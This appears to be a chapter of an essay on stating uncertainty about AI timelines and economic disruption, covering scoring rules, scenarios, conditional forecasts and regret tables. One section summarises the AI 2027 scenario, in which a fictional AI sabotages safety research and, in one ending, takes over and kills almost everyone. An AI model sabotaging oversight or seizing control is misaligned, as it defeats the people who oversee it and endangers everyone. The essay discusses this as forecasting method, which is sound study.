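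A date for disruption also has to include the lag after the capability arrives. In Wiblin's interview *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (July 2026), Ord suggested that even a superintelligent system might at first resemble a brilliant graduate with no experience. He guessed that it could take between six months and 20 years to perform at a senior level, depending on the job. Suppose the capability is equally likely to arrive in 3 or 13 years, and disruption is equally likely to follow 2 or 16 years later. The total is then 5, 15, 19 or 29 years. If the two waits are independent, there is a 25% chance that both are short, which is the only way disruption comes within ten years. If a short first wait always meant a short second one, the chance would be 50%. Adding a typical lag to a median date leaves out both the range of possible dates and the effect of any link between the two waits.

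### Objections to wide distributions

A wide range of dates can hide a lack of analysis, because anyone can say "between 3 and 100 years" without having studied the subject. The best protection is to ask a forecaster what would have to be true for the event to come early or late. Ord's answer is that it comes early if AI research is mostly a matter of small improvements that AI can make by itself. It comes late if AI has many more skills to master after the current benchmarks, if spending on computing power can't keep growing at the same rate, or if AI can't learn well where nobody can quickly check its answers. For example, to learn to run a profitable café the way it learned mathematics, AI would first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Ord gave this interview months before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed, so his median, still 2038 at the time, may have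 moved since.

A wide range of dates can still imply a strong claim that AI will not transform the world soon. Someone who spreads the probability evenly over the next hundred years gives only 5% to the next five, while Ord gives those five years about 20%. Two equally wide forecasts can therefore justify different decisions.

Critics can also say that the people Ord wants to defer to are not independent. If ten forecasters rely on one model, a mixture with equal weights counts that model ten times. A reader can reduce this problem by weighting methods instead of people, for example by giving a third each to capability trends, the history of adoption and surveys. But no weighting can correct an error that all forecasters share. Nearly all of them underestimated benchmark progress in 2021 and 2022, and combining their forecasts could not have fixed that. The possibility of shared errors is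 a reason to make the mixture somewhat wider still.

Agreement between forecasters is also weaker evidence of skill than it looks. *When AI Advisors Agree* (2026) tested a panel of AI systems that forecast changes in market prices. Their average error was 10.3 percentage points on the quarter of forecasts where they agreed most, and 21.1 on the quarter where they agreed least. A rule that always predicted no change had nearly the same errors on those forecasts, 9.9 and 21.2 points. The systems agreed most when prices were about to change little, and they added no skill of their own. If human forecasters are similar, their disagreement about AI dates at least suggests that the question is hard, which is most of what Ord's argument requires.

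The most practical complaint about a vague forecast, such as "some time in the next few decades", is that it can never be wrong. But anyone can score a forecast that gives a probability for every year, as Ana's, Ben's and Chloe's do, even if the distribution is wide.

### How to score a distribution

A good scoring rule gives forecasters no reason to report anything except what they believe. Statisticians call such a rule *proper*. The Brier score, which Tetlock and colleagues used, has this property. If a forecaster believes that an event has probability *p* but reports *q*, the expected score is

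*p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)².

Lower scores are better, and the second term is zero only if *q* equals *p*. Someone who believes the probability is 30% and reports 30% expects a score of 0.21. Reporting 10% to look bold, or 50% to look cautious, raises the expected score to 0.25.

*Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) describes the aim of forecasting as making distributions as *sharp*, or precise, as possible while keeping them calibrated. The Brier score rewards both. In the town where it rains on three days in ten, the chance of rain might be 50% on the half of days when the wind is from the west and 10% on the other half.

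| Forecast | Average Brier score |
|---|---|
| 30% every day | 0.21 |
| 50% in a west wind, 10% otherwise | 0.17 |
| 90% in a west wind, 10% otherwise | 0.25 |

The first two forecasters are both calibrated, but the second scores better because she took the wind into account. The third also noticed the wind but exaggerated its effect, and so scores worse than the first, who ignored it. Greater precision improves a forecaster's score when good evidence supports it and worsens the score when it doesn't.

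A scorer can grade a forecast of a date by treating each deadline as a separate question. Suppose the event comes after 15 years, so that it has not happened by the deadlines at 5 and 10 years but has happened by the one at 20. The average Brier score over the three deadlines is 0.34 for Ana, 0.10 for Ben and 0.11 for Chloe. Their mean is 0.18, and the mixture scores 0.14. Ben and Chloe beat the mixture, but nobody could have known that in advance. If the event had come after three years, Ana would have had by far the best score. Whenever the event comes, the mixture's score is better than the mean of the three by about 0.05, because the margin depends only on how far the forecasters disagree. So a reader who can't tell which forecaster is best does better on average by using the mixture than by picking a forecaster at random.

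The three deadlines still concern one event, so luck strongly affects the result. A forecaster who wants a meaningful score before the 2040s should also publish probabilities for many smaller questions, such as how many self-driving taxi trips there will be next year or in what share of working hours people will use AI.

### Ranges of probabilities

Some forecasters prefer to give a range of probabilities instead of a single one, such as a 5% to 40% chance of mass layoffs before 2030. Philosophers call these *imprecise probabilities*. They differ from an 80% interval, which is a range of dates, because they give a range of probabilities for one yes-or-no question. They are attractive because they show how good the evidence is. An insurer who has counted thousands of fires and an adviser who is guessing may both say 20%, but only the insurer could justify narrowing this to 19–21%.

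An honest range of probabilities is harder to act on than a single probability. The wage insurance scheme discussed earlier costs £1 billion to prepare and saves £10 billion if mass layoffs come. If the probability of mass layoffs is 5%, the government should expect to lose £0.5 billion, and if it is 40%, the government should expect to gain £3 billion. A range of 5% to 40% therefore does not settle whether to go ahead. The government also needs a rule, such as planning for the highest probability in the range, and its choice of rule then determines the decision, as a single probability would have done.

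A government that approves a project only if it is worthwhile at every probability in the range can miss a certain gain. Suppose one project costs £2 billion and returns £10 billion only if mass layoffs come, while another costs £7 billion and returns £10 billion only if they do not. At a 5% chance of layoffs, the first has an expected return of only £0.5 billion, so the government rejects it. At a 40% chance, the second has an expected return of only £6 billion, so the government rejects that too. Yet the two together cost £9 billion and return £10 billion whether or not the layoffs come. If the government used a single probability, it would approve the first project at anything above 20% and the second at anything below 30%, so it would never reject both.

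Defenders of imprecise probabilities can fairly answer that a sensible government would consider the projects together and see the guaranteed profit, but different ministries often make such decisions months apart. Ranges are also hard to score. If the layoffs happen, a forecast of 40% scores 0.36 and one of 5% scores 0.90, so a forecaster who gave a range of 5% to 40% can claim either score. It seems best to use a range to check whether a decision depends on the exact probability, and then to state one probability to act on and be judged by.

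### What a complete forecast contains

A reader can use and score a dated forecast if it has six parts. The example in the table is about disruption rather than capability, and its numbers are invented.

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Event | Mass unemployment in the United States |
| Definition | The official monthly rate is at least 10% for three months in a row, whatever the cause |
| Conditions | None: the probabilities allow for anything governments may do |
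| Percentiles | 10% by 2030, 25% by 2036, 50% by 2050, 75% by 2085 |
| Probability of never | 20% that it does not happen before 2100 |
| Last revised | 5 December 2026 |

A forecast's percentiles have to be consistent with its probability that the event never happens. If there is a 20% chance that the event does not happen this century, the 90th percentile cannot fall before 2100. A forecaster who gives an earlier date for it is probably assuming that the event will happen.

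The Forecasting Research Institute comes close to this standard with its expert panel's forecast of AGI, but its summary of the results defines AGI in two ways. In the main text, AI has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile, while a footnote refers to top human performance, which is a higher bar.

Definitions matter more as the event gets closer. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain, which has a clear outline from the valley but no visible edge up close. A piece in *Nature* argued in February 2026 that existing systems already counted as AGI. If a forecaster hasn't written down a definition, people could therefore disagree about whether the forecast was right, wrong or still undecided. Tying the forecast to an official statistic avoids this problem, but an ordinary recession could then count as a success for the forecast.

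Forecasters often leave out the date of revision, though adding it takes only a few words. Kokotajlo's distribution in Ord's essay was already going out of date in April 2026, when he and his colleagues moved his median for an Automated Coder more than a year earlier. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with him from late July, give his median for the full automation of AI research as the end of 2028. His earlier median of 2030 was for a different event, AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so part of the difference of about two years comes from the change of event rather than from a revised forecast.

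## How to state uncertainty about the form of disruption

A forecaster can spread the probability of an event along a timeline and give a median date, but can't give a median form of disruption, because forms have no natural order. For example, nothing lies halfway between a future in which accountants lose work first and one in which drivers do. Form also has several parts that can vary separately, such as who loses work, who receives the gains and how institutions respond. Even three possibilities for each of these make 27 combinations.

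Forecasters who give each part of a disruption its own probability also have to say how the parts depend on each other, because people experience the combination. Suppose a forecaster gives mass layoffs by 2035 a 40% chance and a generous new benefit for displaced workers a 50% chance. If the two are independent, there is a 20% chance of layoffs without the benefit. That chance falls to zero if governments always respond to layoffs with the benefit, and rises to 40% if they never do.

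Forecasters mainly use three tools to express uncertainty about the form of disruption. A scenario describes one possible combination of changes in detail, a conditional forecast gives the probability of one change if another happens, and an impact scale rates the overall size of the disruption with a single number.

### What detail adds to a scenario

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* (2025) is a month-by-month story. In late 2026, AI starts to take jobs. Junior software engineers struggle to find work, people who can manage teams of AIs earn a great deal, and 10,000 people protest in Washington. In 2027, AI takes over research at OpenBrain, a fictional American company, and China steals one of its models. OpenBrain's staff find signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, somebody tells the *New York Times*, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down.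 The story has two endings: one in which the committee carries on and AI has killed almost everyone by 2030, and one in which it slows down and keeps control of the AI.

A forecast of unemployment could not have shown that some workers in an occupation might gain while others lose. Early US payroll figures fit the scenario, in which junior staff lose ground first, though they had begun losing ground before the scenario was published.

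Detail also gives critics something definite to dispute, which a forecast that AI will be "transformative" does not. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025) expected a longer wait but set aside the argument about dates. He instead questioned one assumption about the later part of the scenario, in which the leading AI rapidly gains "godlike economic and destructive powers".

Writing a scenario can also teach its writers something. In *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (Filan, 2026), Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, recalls trying to write a good ending in which making AI safe takes much longer than two or three months. The team could not come up with political events that would plausibly allow so long a delay. A small team's failure to imagine such events is weak evidence that they can't happen, but the team did learn which part of a good outcome most needed an explanation.

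### Why detail lowers probability

Each added detail is another way for a scenario to be wrong. The probabilities multiply, as with the three premises about job loss. If a scenario has six steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. Sarma and colleagues report that sceptics' main complaint about such scenarios is that a series of plausible steps can be implausible as a whole.

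Steps in a story often share a cause, so each becomes more likely once the earlier ones have happened. If the first step has an 80% chance and each of the other five has a 95% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole story has a 62% chance. A critic who judges each step in isolation and multiplies the chances will get too low a figure.

A low probability for the exact story is also weak evidence against its main claim. *AI 2027* gives the AI particular goals, though Lifland, a co-author, told Filan that the team gave those goals a chance of perhaps 10% or 20%. The plot needs only goals that conflict with people's, and many others would. Other details matter more, such as the AI killing everyone, which is the event readers are most likely to remember. Even assuming that an AI with its own goals had taken over, Lifland thinks this less than 50% likely, and he says many of the team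 were close to 50% when they wrote the scenario.

Choosing the most likely event at every step doesn't produce a typical future either. Lifland gives the example of an extraordinary event with a 3% chance each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out, but the chance that it happens at least once in two years is 1 − 0.97²⁴, or 52%. Lifland thinks the team should perhaps have included more shocks, though critics would then have singled out those shocks.

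The same method can make a story move too fast. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Thoughts on AI 2027* compares the method to planning a building project by imagining that each stage goes as expected. If each of six stages independently has an 80% chance of taking three months and a 20% chance of taking a year, a plan that uses the most likely length for every stage lasts 18 months. But there is a 74% chance of at least one delay, and the project's median length is 27 months and its average nearly 29.

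### How readers turned a story into a date

Newspapers compared the scenario's most likely year with a later median, as the previous section described. According to the AI Futures Project, the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror also made the simpler mistake of implying that its forecasters had been confident of a milestone in 2027.

The AI 2027 forecasters said they were uncertain, but they put the year in the title. Lifland told Filan that the title helped focus attention on the date more than the team had expected. He thinks this did some good, because many readers realized that AI could advance quickly, but some were annoyed to learn that 2027 was not the team's median forecast.

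The team also described the scenario in ways that are hard to reconcile. The scenario's introduction calls it "our best guess" and gives predictive accuracy as the goal. On the day of publication, co-author Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, suggested reading it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning that about four in five possible futures would be slower. Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028 while the team was writing, and Alexander admitted that they kept 2027 partly because changing it "would be annoying". A median is easier to revise than a plot, because moving a plot by a year means rewriting events that depend on each other. In November 2025, the team added a note to the introduction saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive.

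Marcus makes a more basic criticism in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He respects the team's abilities, but thinks the scenario substitutes storytelling for forecasting and asserts its central premise about the scale of AI's impact without arguing for it. This is partly unfair, because the team did publish separate forecasts of computing power, timing and AI's goals. But Lifland says the timing forecasts mostly explained the team's reasoning after it had settled the plot. He also says that a story feels more real to readers than an abstract argument. This helps a scenario get attention, but it can mislead readers about the odds, because each added detail makes the scenario less likely.

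AI 2027 makes a good case for writing a detailed scenario. It calls this "an impossible task", like predicting how a third world war would go, but points out that the American military still plays through a war over Taiwan. Writing out the whole sequence of events exposes questions that a summary hides. It also lets others check the result, and the AI Futures Project could grade the scenario's predictions for 2025 only because they were specific. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote AI 2027, had written a less careful scenario in 2021 that correctly foresaw American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million.

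Readers can use a scenario like this well if they know how certain each part is. By its own account, this one mostly extends existing trends up to the end of 2026. From 2027 it depends on how much AI speeds up its own development, and it allows for this stage going up to about five times faster or slower. A year in this part of the story could therefore take between about ten weeks and five years.

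A writer should also say whether a scenario is a prediction or a proposal. *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Lifland and colleagues published in 2026, is partly a proposal, because the American government in it does what the team hopes it will do. Publishing several scenarios together, as CFG did for policymakers in *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, keeps readers from mistaking a single storyline for the forecast, though they may assume the storylines are equally likely unless someone gives the odds.

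### Forecasts with a condition attached

A minister who hears that there is a 20% chance of mass layoffs still doesn't know whether any policy would change that figure. Sarma and colleagues think this is one reason governments have made little use of forecasts, and they recommend asking how the forecast would change under each policy.

The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues answered questions of this kind. They expected rapid AI progress to reduce labour-force participation from 62.6% to 59.1% by 2030. In that scenario, they expected a retraining programme, the policy they liked best, to raise participation by one percentage point, or about 2.8 million people. That would offset less than a third of the fall, and they gave the programme a 10% chance of becoming law. They expected a universal basic income to lower participation by two points.

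A conditional forecast can still be very uncertain. The economists' 80% interval for labor force participation in 2050, given rapid AI progress, ran from 45.5% to 61%. The top of that range is close to today's rate, while at the bottom most adults would neither have a job nor be looking for one.

The main drawback of conditional forecasts is that nobody can score them unless the condition comes true. The economists thought rapid progress by 2030 unlikely, so most of their work on that scenario will probably never be tested. Conditional forecasts can also mislead readers about causes. Governments tend to expand retraining when jobs are already disappearing, so employment may be low in futures with a large retraining programme even if the programme helps. Karger and colleagues avoided most of this problem by asking what each policy would change if the government introduced it on its own.

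### The Technological Richter Scale

The ten-point scale on which the expert panel rated AI's importance by 2040 comes from the writer Nate Silver, who modelled it on the Richter scale for earthquakes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the average probabilities for each level were:

| Level | Description | Example | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
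| 7 or below | Technology of the decade, or less | Credit cards | 30% | 34.5% |
| 8 | Technology of the century | Electricity | 35% | 34% |
| 9 | Technology of the millennium | Agriculture | 24% | 23% |
| 10 | Technology of the epoch | The rise of humans | 11% | 8.5% |

The first row is 100% minus the sum of the other three. Experts thus gave a 70% chance that AI would matter at least as much as electricity within 14 years, and a 35% chance that it would matter more. Their opinions had also become more concentrated. Among those who answered in both 2025 and 2026, the share who thought level 8 most likely rose from 38% to 53%.

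These answers allow for a very large change without describing how it would happen, so narrative details can't distort them. They also include information that the panel's average rating of about 8 leaves out. In *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Silver's explanation that the scale is logarithmic, like the original Richter scale, on which Silver says each level is ten times as powerful as the one below.

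If the experts meant this literally, their expected impact is far above level 8. If the impact of electricity is 1, level 9 is 10 and level 10 is 100. The expected impact is then 0.35 × 1 + 0.24 × 10 + 0.11 × 100, or about 14 times that of electricity, and the 11% chance of level 10 accounts for four-fifths of it. Nobody can measure whether agriculture mattered exactly ten times as much as electricity, so the figure 14 means little by itself. But a planner who looks only at the average level would overlook level 10, which contributes most to the expected impact.

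The scale measures only the size of a technology's impact, so a single level can't show what the effects are or whether they are good or bad. A technology of the century could make most people richer or put them out of work, and it could do good and harm at once. In the same survey, 72.7% of experts expected AI to make people better at solving problems, while 68.4% expected it to make them worse at forming meaningful relationships. The forecasts will also be hard to check in 2040, because no statistical office publishes the level a technology has reached.

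### The trouble with bundled scenarios

A survey can also describe a few complete futures and ask how likely each one is. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for 2030. Critics objected that the panel could not answer "none of them". Even the slow scenario assumed noticeable progress in programming and robotics. Forecasters who expected much less still had to count their view as "slow", and that label may have made the progress described seem like the minimum.

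The institute answered that it had asked which scenario would match reality *best*, so "slow" included anything slower. It agreed that its report should have said so. Karger and colleagues put a similar question to economists, who gave the slow scenario a 39% chance. That 39% likewise includes the possibility that AI will do less than the scenario describes.

A second, more serious problem was that the question asked what percentage of the panel would choose each scenario in 2030, but the institute reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as a probability. An expert who is sure that progress will be ambiguous and split the panel in half should answer 50%. So should an expert who thinks a unanimous vote for "rapid" and no votes for it are equally likely, and the only possibilities. An expert's correct answer can also differ from the probability they give rapid progress. Suppose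 they give it a 25% chance, and expect 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it does not. They should then answer 0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 10%, or 30%.

The institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". It defended asking about votes because people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and a count of votes gives it a result to score forecasts against. That is a good reason, but the correction can't show what respondents meant, and at least one superforecaster has said he misread the question. Asking for the probability as well as the vote would have been safer.

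Combining several capabilities in one scenario makes it harder to judge, even when the wording is clear. By 2030, AI might meet the rapid scenario's standard in programming but only the slow scenario's standard in housework. Anyone choosing the best match would then have to decide which mattered more. A separate forecast about robots would be much more useful to someone planning care for the elderly.

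### From scenarios to a choice

Sarma and colleagues advise planners to use forecasts to decide which scenarios to prepare for, instead of planning around a single best-guess date. They recommend choosing scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences and have received too little preparation. Defence planners already prepare for an attack on Taiwan this way, without first agreeing on its probability.

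A *regret table* helps connect such scenarios to a decision. Regret is how much more a choice costs than the best choice in the same scenario. In the example below, preparing early costs 3 whatever happens and prevents all the damage, while waiting costs 0, 5 or 20 depending on how fast AI progresses. The costs are invented, but the odds are roughly those economists gave in the survey by Karger and colleagues.

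| | Slow (39%) | Moderate (47%) | Rapid (14%) | Average cost | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of preparing early | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | |
| Cost of waiting | 0 | 5 | 20 | 5.2 | |
| Regret from preparing early | 3 | 0 | 0 | | 3 |
| Regret from waiting | 0 | 2 | 17 | | 17 |

Preparing early is better by both measures. It costs less on average, and at worst it wastes 3, while waiting could leave someone 17 worse off than necessary. The result doesn't depend on precise odds. If the chance of rapid progress were only 4%, and slow progress were more likely by the same amount, waiting would still cost slightly more than 3 on average.

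It depends much more on the costs:

| Assumption | Average cost of preparing | Average cost of waiting | Largest regret from preparing | Largest regret from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 3 | 5.2 | 3 | 17 |
| Preparing costs 7 | 7 | 5.2 | 7 | 13 |
| Preparing costs 12 | 12 | 5.2 | 12 | 8 |
| Preparing costs 3 but prevents only half the damage | 5.6 | 5.2 | 3 | 7 |

If preparing costs 12, waiting is better by both measures. If it costs 7, waiting is cheaper on average but carries the larger possible regret, so the choice depends on how much a government would pay to avoid the worst case. In the last row, preparing prevents only half the damage and is no longer the cheaper choice on average, even at the original price. This is the most troubling result for advocates of early action, because nobody knows how well retraining or wage insurance would work in a rapid transition.

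The costs of preparing are also easy to underestimate. Sarma and colleagues mention rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't, and research that nobody attempts because of those rules. Nobody can count the inventions lost this way. They also warn that fear of a catastrophe can justify almost any spending. The regret measure is especially prone to this problem because it ignores probability. Adding a scenario with a one in a thousand chance in which waiting costs 200 would raise the largest regret to 197, but would raise the average cost by only about 0.2.

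### Triggers for thinking again

Sarma and colleagues recommend that a government decide in advance which observable events should prompt it to reconsider its plans. Two of their examples are AI completing several-week software projects on its own and AI automating more than half of AI research. If either happens, planners should revise any plan that assumed a long wait.

The first example shows how exact a trigger has to be. In November, METR estimated that the best AI had a 50% time horizon of about a working week. If the horizon keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will reach two weeks around March 2027. But if "completing" a task means succeeding 80% of the time, the same trend won't reach two weeks until around October, so two officials using the same trigger could decide seven months apart that it had been met.

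Triggers also give false alarms. Suppose a trigger has an 80% chance of going off if progress is going to be rapid and a 20% chance otherwise. If the initial chance of rapid progress is 14%, as the economists estimate, the trigger goes off 28% of the time, and when it does, the chance of rapid progress rises to 39%. That justifies reviewing the plan, but rapid progress is still less likely than not.

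This is one reason to be careful with automatic "trip wires". Sarma and colleagues add that AI has already passed professional examinations and many other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and none of them caused a dramatic change in policy. People dispute what a threshold means when AI crosses it, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody foresaw. Sarma and colleagues see triggers mainly as a way to organise regular reviews.

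Even an unreliable trigger can be valuable, though. Take the case in which preparing now costs 7 and waiting costs 5.2 on average. Suppose a government waits and prepares only if the trigger goes off, when preparing costs 8 because it has to hurry. If late preparation still prevents all the damage, the average cost falls to 4.7.

The advantage disappears if hurrying raises the cost above about 9.5, or if the preparations take too long to help. Sarma and colleagues point out that new benefit systems and retraining capacity need years of legislation and administrative work. A government that wants to rely on a trigger therefore has to build the slowest of these preparations before the trigger goes off.
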